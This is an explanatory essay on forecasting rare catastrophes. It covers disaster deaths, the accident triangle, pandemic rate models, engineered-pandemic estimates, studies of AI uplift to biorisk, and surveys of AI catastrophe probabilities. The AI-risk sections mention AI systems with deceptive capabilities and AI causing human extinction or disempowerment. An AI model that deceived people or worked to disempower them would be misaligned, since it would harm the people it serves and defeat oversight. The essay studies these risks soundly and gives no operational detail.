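Deaths from natural disasters are the strongest example of small and large harms falling together. A cyclone killed more than 300,000 people in Bangladesh in 1970, and another killed about 140,000 in 1991. Cyclone Amphan, one of the strongest storms on record in the Bay of Bengal, killed 26 people in Bangladesh in 2020. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* (2024) attributes the decline to early warnings, evacuation and greater resilience.

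Weather-related disasters killed more than 50,000 people a year worldwide around 1970 and fewer than 20,000 by the 2010s, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures reported in Manila Bulletin's *Early warning systems send disaster deaths plunging*. BBC's *Why is extreme weather killing fewer people?* reports that the number of recorded disasters rose fivefold over roughly the same period. Deaths per recorded disaster therefore fell by a factor of more than twelve. Better recording of small disasters probably exaggerates both the rise in frequency and the fall in severity, but it can't explain the fall in total deaths.

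Our World in Data separates disaster risk into the hazard, the number of people exposed to it, and their vulnerability. Storms have not become weaker and more people live in their path, but vulnerability has fallen enough to outweigh both. Unlike a levee, a warning system has no design height above which it stops working, and it saves the most lives in the largest storms. But it doesn't protect buildings, and Cyclone Amphan still caused huge economic losses. A forecaster who measures severity in money may therefore find a different trend from one who counts deaths.

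The progress is also uneven. Debarati Guha-Sapir, an epidemiologist who studies disasters, told the Los Angeles Times that deaths were level or rising in some of the poorest countries, especially in Africa (*U.N. official highlights how better preparation has shrunk disaster deaths*, 2024). Cyclone Nargis killed well over 100,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, so the global decline doesn't rule out another storm that deadly.

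### The accident triangle

Safety managers have long hoped that preventing minor accidents would also prevent deaths. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who in the 1930s analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and reported 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. The numbers form a triangle when drawn as layers. If the ratio were fixed and all three layers had the same causes, halving minor injuries would halve major ones.

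Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's data are no longer available. Yorio and Moore (2018) also found, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, that earlier studies disagreed about whether minor and serious accidents have similar causes. Marriott argues in *Triangular fallacy* that there are few if any causal links between the two, and that the triangle draws effort away from the most dangerous activities. The Safety Mag reports that minor injuries have declined steadily in recent years while serious ones have not, but its article is about a study by a consultancy that sells safety advice.

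In the best test, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), Moore, Yorio and colleagues followed 27,466 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether each extra incident at a mine in one year raised the chance of a fatal accident there the next year.

| One more of these in a year | Chance of a fatal accident next year | The same, adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times as high | 1.37 times |
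| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |

Much of the raw association probably reflects size, since a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind. The researchers note that the adjustment may also hide some real effects, because hours worked influence minor injuries too. They conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths even if the causes differ, perhaps through a better safety culture. Their results don't establish this, because a mine with many minor injuries can be more dangerous for other reasons. The study also counts a disaster that killed 29 miners in 2010 the same as an accident that killed one, so it can't show whether minor incidents predict the size of the worst accidents.

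The causes of the accidents are more informative. Handling materials caused 34% of the injuries that led to lost or restricted days, but it was not among the ten leading causes of death, the smallest of which accounted for 1.3% of deaths. A mine operator who eliminated handling injuries could report a third fewer lost-time injuries while preventing at most about 1% of deaths. Roof falls made up 73% of near misses and 9% of deaths, and whether a roof fall kills depends largely on whether anyone is underneath. If operators reinforced the roofs and near misses fell as a result, deaths from roof falls would probably fall too. But that drop in near misses would be no reason to expect fewer deaths from haulage vehicles, the leading cause of death at 29%.

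## Forecasting when the yearly probability is changing

The causes of a catastrophe can change during the period a forecast covers. With pandemics, people keep moving into places where animals carry unfamiliar viruses, laboratories can alter pathogens in ways that haven't occurred in nature, and vaccines arrive sooner than they used to. A past frequency reflects past conditions, so to apply it to the next fifty years, a forecaster has to judge how such changes will affect the yearly rate, and then add up the risk over those years.

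### Adding up a moving rate

If λ(t) is the yearly rate at time t, the probability of at least one event in T years is

P = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t)dt),

where the integral runs from 0 to T. To derive this, divide the period into steps so short that the rate barely changes within each. The chance of getting through a step of length dt without an event is e^(−λ(t)dt). The chance of getting through all of them is the product, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. The integral is the sum of those exponents, and it equals the expected number of events.

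Suppose the rate starts at 0.25% a year. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimates roughly this current rate for a pandemic as intense as the influenza of 1918–1920. If the rate then changes linearly, its integral is the average of the first and last rates times the number of years.

| Rate over 50 years | Rate at the end | Expected number of pandemics | Chance of at least one |
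|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25% | 0.125 | 11.8% |
| Triples | 0.75% | 0.25 | 22.1% |
| Falls to a third | 0.083% | 0.083 | 8.0% |

The chance is nearly three times as high on the rising path as on the falling one, although today's rate is the same.

The difference grows with the length of the forecast. At a constant rate, another such pandemic is certain to happen eventually. If the rate instead fell by 2% a year forever, the expected number of future pandemics of this kind would be 0.0025/0.02, or 0.125, and there would be an 88% chance that none ever happened.

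### Epidemics since 1600

Marani and colleagues estimated the starting rate from a record of epidemics going back to 1600. To study how deadly epidemics are, they used 395 epidemics from before the end of 1945 and had death tolls for 182 of them. They left out later epidemics, and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, to see how diseases behave when medicine doesn't stop them.

An epidemic's intensity is the number of deaths it causes per year as a share of world population. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand a year. A slow epidemic can kill as many people as a fast one at a much lower intensity, so a forecaster who wants expected deaths also needs to know how long epidemics last.

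A generalised Pareto distribution fitted the epidemics' intensities well, with a tail exponent of 0.71. With that exponent, doubling the intensity threshold reduces the number of epidemics above it by only 39%. Under this fit, each epidemic has about a 1 in 280 chance of being at least as intense as the 1918 influenza pandemic.

Marani and colleagues calculated a yearly probability by combining the distribution of epidemic intensity with the number of epidemics in each year. If P(i) is the chance that one epidemic stays below intensity i, the chance that all n epidemics in a year stay below it is P(i)^n. They averaged this over 20-year periods and subtracted the result from one to get the chance that at least one epidemic in a year reaches that intensity. They kept the intensity distribution fixed, while the number of epidemics varied up to ninefold. Around 1918, an epidemic at least as intense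 as the 1918 influenza had a 1.1% chance of occurring in any year, or once in 91 years on average. At the rate of epidemics from 2000 to 2019, one would occur once in 400 years on average.

Marani and colleagues then projected an increase in the rate at which new infectious diseases emerge. Other researchers had found that this rate rose between 1940 and 2000, and had linked the rise to environmental change. Marani and colleagues calculate that if the rate tripled, a pandemic like that of 1918 would occur about every 127 years.

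Their own record gives only weak support for this projection, since the estimated risk has fallen more than fourfold since 1918. Small outbreaks may have become more frequent without a matching increase in large epidemics, or doctors may have become better at detecting small outbreaks. The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as an epidemic. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemics from 1990 to 2019, about 40 a year, and reports rising frequency in many poorer countries. Marani and colleagues' figures imply fewer than one a year recently, partly because they merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease.

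Their best-known result is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime, which they take to be 100 years. They define such a pandemic as eight times as intense as COVID-19 had been when they wrote, because they assumed that lockdowns and other measures had prevented most of the deaths. It would return every 209 years on average. A pandemic with the intensity they observed would return every 59 years on average, which gives an 82% chance in a century.

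They say that a tripling of disease emergence could raise the 38% to 76%. That calculation applies the tripled rate from the first year. If the rate instead rose linearly to three times its present level over the century, the formula for a changing rate would give 62%.

### Whether epidemics have a heavy tail

The severity distribution is also disputed. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the methods they had used for wars to the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC and concluded that the tail was extremely heavy. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a lighter tail, fitted them at least as well.

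Corral simulated sets of 72 epidemics from the fitted log-normal, ran the same checks on them, and found that they looked just like the real record. When he fitted a power law only to epidemics above a threshold, the tail exponent rose with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds. A log-normal produces this kind of drift, whereas a power law would have given a roughly stable exponent. For the 21 largest epidemics, the log-normal did not fit significantly better than a power law, but the same was true for the largest simulated epidemics.

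The choice matters a great deal for the mean. Corral calculated the expected death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people:

| Method | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Average of the 18 such epidemics on record | 21 million |
| Log-normal | 109 million |
| Power law with an exponent below 1 | infinite |

Even the log-normal, the lighter-tailed model, gives a mean five times the sample mean. But with Corral's published parameters, more than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. Cutting the distribution off at the world's population gives a mean of about 54 million, and counting those epidemics as killing everyone gives about 68 million. Either way, the sample mean is probably too low, even if Cirillo and Taleb are wrong about the shape of the tail.

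Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Marani and colleagues, who had data on more epidemics and fitted a curve that doesn't assume a heavy tail. But a log-normal can look like a power law over the range of a historical record, so their fit is less reliable for pandemics far worse than any on record. In a conference abstract, they estimate that a pandemic killing most of humanity now has an average recurrence time of less than 12,000 years. Such a pandemic would be almost ninety times as intense as the 1918 influenza if it killed that many people within a year.

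Corral also warns against inferring trends from the dates of epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb's data include only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Corral attributes most of this variation to missing records, and lists ten epidemics in Spain alone that killed more than 10,000 people but are not in the data.

### Adding engineered pandemics

No historical rate includes a danger that didn't exist at the time. If a new cause works independently of the old ones, its rate can simply be added:

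λ(t) = λ_natural(t) + λ_engineered(t).

Forecasts for several dates can show how people expect each part to change. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, estimated the chance of pandemics that would kill more than 1% of the world's population. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts their answers into yearly rates. If the probability is P₁ by one date and P₂ by a later one, the implied rate between them is

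λ = ln[(1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)]/years between the dates.

| Pathogen and forecasters | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered, experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

The experts put the total risk from engineered pathogens at 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Their figures imply that the yearly risk nearly doubles after 2030 and then falls sevenfold after 2050. Few of them may have had that path in mind, since people often fail to make long-range totals consistent.

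The gap between natural and engineered pandemic risk also depends on severity. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. For a pandemic killing more than a billion people by 2100, the median answers were 5% for a natural one and 10% for an engineered one, a ratio of two. For human extinction they were 0.05% and 2%, a ratio of forty. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human potential, differ by a factor of 300 between natural and engineered pandemics. If these judgements are right, a multiplier taken from ordinary pandemics would be far too low for extinction.

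### Three estimates of extinction from engineered pandemics

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimated the risk of extinction in three ways. One used the 2008 survey's estimate of a 2% risk by 2100, or about 0.022% a year.

They also started from an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidents in US research on dangerous pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse.

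Their remaining approach used power laws. For biological and chemical terrorism, a tail exponent of 0.5 gives each attack a 1.4 in 100,000 chance of killing more than five billion people. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons caused the deaths, and the same 10% chance of extinction.

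| Approach | Extinction risk per million years of exposure at that yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Survey | about 220 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.016 to 0.8 |
| Terrorism, power law | 1.4 |
| War, power law | 0.5 |

The highest figure is nearly 14,000 times the lowest, partly because the calculations cover different dangers. But even the highest figures for research, terrorism and war add up to only 2.7, about an eightieth of the survey's figure.

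Much of the remaining gap comes from assumptions that are not based on data. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen 1 in 100, the research estimate would have been a hundred times higher, with an upper end of 80. The starting probability is also disputed. Beard and colleagues compared estimates for influenza research that differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

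Raising the exponent in the terrorism estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the result ninefold. The estimate's base rate is also too high, because it includes attacks that killed no one, while the power law starts at one death. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite for 1972 to 2014 killed anyone. Counting only that attack would lower the estimate about fortyfold.

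Of these approaches, only the survey could include future technology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, which is that advanced biological weapons may become much easier to build. We can't tell from the gap between the estimates whether the respondents were right to expect this or were simply poor judges of small probabilities.

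### How AI might change the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a more recent study of one such change, a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They also estimated how that probability would change if large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, reached certain levels of ability.

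| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against users bypassing a model's restrictions, together with mandatory screening of customers and orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA. The experts judged that these safeguards would remove about 90% of the increase.

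Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. A test by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts may have expected that an AI able to pass the test would also be a good laboratory assistant, and those abilities can develop separately.

A later experiment gave reason to think they had. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 5.2% of those with access to language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Those are about four and five people, respectively, so the trial could easily have missed a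 doubling of the completion rate. It also tested only models available in mid-2025.

The institute had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results, and their median predictions were 27% with language models and 12% without. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, and their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. This question also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage, so its figures are not strictly comparable with those of the earlier study. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the original answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

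Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. The median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success thus raised the estimated risk only a little more than twofold. One possible reason is that better laboratory skills would affect only some routes to an outbreak. If those routes make up a share s of the original risk, and AI multiplies their rate by m, the total rate is multiplied by

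1 + s(m − 1).

With m = 5, a share of one third would explain the forecasters' answer.

A model of each step can make such assumptions explicit. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic. In one scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza and helps with planning an attack. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, because Righetti assumes most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. His 90% interval for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% without the AI assistance and 0.6% with it.

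### Multiplying a base rate

All these forecasts can be written as a base rate times a multiplier. If only the base rate comes from a historical record, the forecast looks more empirical than it is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on AI's contribution to biological risk was still at an early stage and often speculative or limited in its methods. The wet-lab trial has since added some evidence, but only about one step towards an outbreak.

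A forecaster without data should use a range of multipliers and average the resulting rates. Suppose multipliers of 1, 2 and 10 seem equally likely. With a base rate of 0.3%, the middle multiplier gives 0.6%, but the mean multiplier of 4.3 gives 1.3%. The highest multiplier accounts for more than three-quarters of that mean, so the result depends mostly on the one-in-three probability assigned to it.

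Forecasters can also count the same trend twice. Suppose the yearly probability of a pandemic has risen linearly from 0.25% to 0.75% over the past fifty years. The average is 0.5%. A forecaster who multiplies this average by three to account for the threefold increase gets 1.5%, which is twice the current probability. The correct multiplier is 1.5.

Expert baselines can also include a trend. The 0.3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was a forecast for 2028, so it presumably allowed for some chance that AI would improve. If an expert gave a 10% chance to the condition that raises the risk to 1.5%, the risk in the other 90% of cases must average about 0.17% to produce an overall 0.3%. The 1.5% is then five times the overall forecast but nine times the risk without that ability. Multiplying the original 0.3% by nine would give 2.7%, almost twice the expert's own answer. Group medians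 don't have to average out exactly as one person's probabilities do, but the same mistake is possible with them.

Projections also go wrong when people respond to the danger. Suppose the risk of a human-caused epidemic jumped to 1.25% a year and safeguards could lower it to 0.4%. Over ten years, the chance of an epidemic would be 11.8% with no safeguards, 5.6% if they began after two years and 3.9% if they began at once. The forecaster therefore has to predict both when governments and companies would act and how well their measures would work.

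For natural pandemics, public health measures could more than offset a large increase in outbreaks. If they cut deaths eightfold in every epidemic, as Marani and colleagues assume they did for COVID-19, an outbreak would have to be eight times as intense as the 1918 influenza to do as much damage. With a tail exponent of 0.71, outbreaks that intense are 4.4 times rarer than ones like 1918, which would more than offset a tripling in the number of outbreaks. But the eightfold figure comes from modelling of some countries, and a future response could be slower or less effective.

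Measures that work against ordinary outbreaks may do little against the worst ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that raising health systems worldwide to minimum international standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They assume the same spending would reduce extinction risk by only 1%, since anyone designing a pathogen to cause extinction would probably try to defeat medical countermeasures.

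Responses can also change the shape of the severity distribution. In a model that Corral describes, an epidemic grows when infected people each infect more than one other person on average, and shrinks when they infect fewer. As deaths rise, people take precautions that push this average down towards one. If it stays at one, the sizes of epidemics follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5. The model is highly idealised, but it shows how a response could prevent many deaths and still leave a heavy tail.

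## What forecasters say about AI catastrophe, and how they were asked

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so forecasters have no past rate to start from, and almost every published probability is a judgement. Some come from *elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people or AI models, and others from researchers who simply state a number. They range from less than 0.1% to 70%. Part of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because people answered questions about different harms, over different periods and on different assumptions.

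### The main surveys and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity and to try to persuade one another. Few changed their minds about AI, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the reasons they disagreed.

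The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's answers to questions about catastrophe, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

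The research group AI Impacts conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers. Its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reported that round's results on extreme risks in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

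In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method with 272 experts in 37 countries, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds between September and November 2025.

AI models have also begun to make these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which takes the median answer of four leading models (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at its launch in September 2026). Two months later, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a question from the AI Impacts survey.

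| Respondents | Date | Harm caused by AI | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | 2022 | At least 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Concerned group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
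| Delphi experts | Late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% for the likeliest of 24 risks |
| Panel experts | May–June 2026 | At least 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | 2% |
| Panel experts | May–June 2026 | One event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | At least 10% of people die | 2050 | 6% |
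| 241 AI models | November 2026 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |

All the probabilities are medians except the Delphi study's, which is a mean.

### One panel, many answers

The expert panel shows how much the question matters, because the same people answered several versions of it in the same month. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI will cause a global catastrophe:

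| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None stated | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The lowest figure in the table, 0.08%, came from the same experts who gave a 62% chance of the smaller harm by 2050. The second figure is almost 800 times the first, and the difference does not come from disagreement between groups.

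The threshold has the largest effect on the forecasts. An event that kills a tenth of humanity causes about 16 million times as many deaths as one that kills 50 people, but the medians for 2050 imply that it happens only 48 times less often. A power law through both points would need a tail exponent of about 0.23, a heavier tail than any of the published fits to battle deaths. The comparison is rough because an event could also meet the lower threshold by causing $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. Still, the experts were probably not extrapolating from accidents to catastrophes. They expected the smaller harm to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and may have thought of a global catastrophe as a different kind of event.

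The superforecasters gave the smaller harm a 70% chance, the experts 62%, and the public 35%. So people who think the worst outcomes are unlikely don't necessarily think AI is safe.

In the panel's forecasts, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is partly because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The comparison can't completely isolate the effect of speed, because a world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways, such as how hard companies are competing.

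### How likely the panel thinks rapid progress is

The three rows of the table also limit how likely rapid progress can be. If progress had to be either slow or rapid, the 2% risk by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Adding a middle scenario with a risk in between would lower that chance. The same calculation gives 24% from the 2030 figures and 37.5% from the 2100 figures. One person would have to use the same chance for all three dates, because the assumption is always about progress by 2030. The panel's figures can imply different chances because each is a separate median.

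The panel's first report wrongly presented 23% as the average expert's probability of the rapid scenario by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of panel members would later say that this scenario best matched reality. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects people to disagree about how to classify it, could answer 23% and still give the rapid scenario no chance. After a critic pointed out the mistake in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the report to match the question's wording. The 23% is close to the 25% calculated from the risk forecasts, but the two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

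A forecast with no stated assumption also includes whatever governments might do about the danger. The panel's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Using a low forecast to argue against regulation would be circular if the forecaster expected regulation to keep the risk low. A reader made this point in a comment on Hanania's post *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

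### Different thresholds in the Delphi study and the researcher survey

The Delphi study seems far more pessimistic than the panel. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no further AI-specific measures. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and cyberattack. Assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and organisations, the experts lowered that estimate to 12% but still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

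Most of the gap comes from the threshold. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, whereas a million deaths would meet Saeri and colleagues' threshold, as would $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cause more than that in losses every year. The losses don't have to come from one disaster, so if they grew from this level, they could reach $100 billion in five years without any single event that people would call a catastrophe.

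The panel's question about smaller harms is a closer comparison. Its experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by then. The Delphi experts gave at least four of their 24 risks a higher probability, even though their threshold was a million deaths and the panel's was 50. Unless intangible harms or accumulated losses explain the difference, the Delphi experts were more worried than the panel.

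The 24 probabilities can't be added up. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks overlap, and one cause, such as a race between companies, could bring about several of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer it. The answers imply only that the combined probability is at least 21.5%.

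The AI Impacts survey has a stricter threshold than the Delphi study but no deadline. It asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could count a disaster in the year 3000, or a future in which everyone survives but has no control. The median answer of 10% therefore doesn't contradict the panel's estimate of 5% by 2100, which counts only deaths.

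That median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio reports that, across three wordings of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been lower, perhaps still 5%. Because people favour round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median a long way or not at all.

### What individual researchers have said

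In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone was ">10% within the next decade". According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he gave this as his personal view and said the risk from existing models was low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects higher figures from other researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

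A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Irving's figure can't be converted to a yearly rate. Williams's figure is also conditional, so he could give a much lower overall probability without contradicting himself if he expected governments to act.

A small change of wording can change the yearly risk that a forecast implies. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's period as "this decade", but the article itself gives it as "within the next decade". If "this decade" means by the end of 2030, his 10% would imply a yearly rate of about 2.4%, more than twice the rate implied by what he wrote.

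None of these researchers published a calculation with their estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. But he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

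### Whether forecasters expect the danger to peak

The four AI models in the Automated AI Risk Outlook gave median probabilities of 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The formula from the section on pandemics converts these cumulative probabilities into the yearly rates below. The same calculation for the panel's experts starts in June 2026 and has no separate figure for the first year.

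| Period | Yearly rate, AI models | Yearly rate, panel experts |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.29% | 0.09% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.14% | 0.06% |

In the models' forecasts, the yearly risk rises almost thirtyfold and then halves. The rise is plausible as a belief, and we would expect it from a forecaster who thinks present systems can't cause a catastrophe but later ones might. A steady increase of 0.06 percentage points a year would fit the first two figures and reach about 0.24% by the end of 2030, close to the average for the following twenty years.

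A coherent forecaster could also expect the fall in risk after 2050. For example, the forecaster might see a 15% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, with a risk of 2.4% a year from 2031, and an 85% chance that it poses no such risk. The probability of a catastrophe is then 5.7% in the first 20 years and 12.2% in 70 years, almost exactly what the models' figures imply. The average risk falls, as the nuclear estimates did, because each year without a catastrophe makes it less likely that AI is dangerous.

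But the fall could equally be an artefact. To keep the rate at 0.29% after 2050, the models' forecast for 2100 would have had to be 18.5% instead of 12.3%. A forecaster who considers each date separately, without checking how much risk that leaves for the years in between, could easily be off by that much. The panel's experts' forecast would have had to be only 6.1% instead of 5%, a difference that rounding could explain.

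Combining the forecasts adds another problem. The median of four answers is the average of the middle two, which may come from different models at each date, so the path of the medians may not match any one model's forecasts. Asking the models directly for the chance of a catastrophe in the fifty years after 2050, if there has been none by then, would settle this. The medians imply 6.7%, compared with 5.6% for the twenty years before 2050. If the answer were much higher, the fall in yearly risk would be an artefact.

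The outlook also tests how the forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model first predicts the best score that any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It then forecasts the risk assuming that the score is at the 75th percentile of its prediction. This assumption raised the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The effect is smaller than the one between the panel's slow and rapid scenarios, which is reasonable because six months of somewhat faster progress is a much smaller change.

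### The disagreement that remains

Some disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the question on extinction or disempowerment, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk's analysis. In the tournament, the experts' median probability of a global catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters'. For extinction, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', at 3% compared with 0.38%.

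The 20% and 0.12% estimates from the adversarial collaboration differ by a factor of 167, but this overstates the gap between typical forecasters because the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

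Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the study's arguments were not what changed their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute considered four explanations for the lack of agreement.

One possible explanation for the disagreement was that the two sides had not listened to each other. But the median sceptic put in 80 hours of work and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well. However, a commenter on the institute's account noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the point that opened the group's own summary, that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

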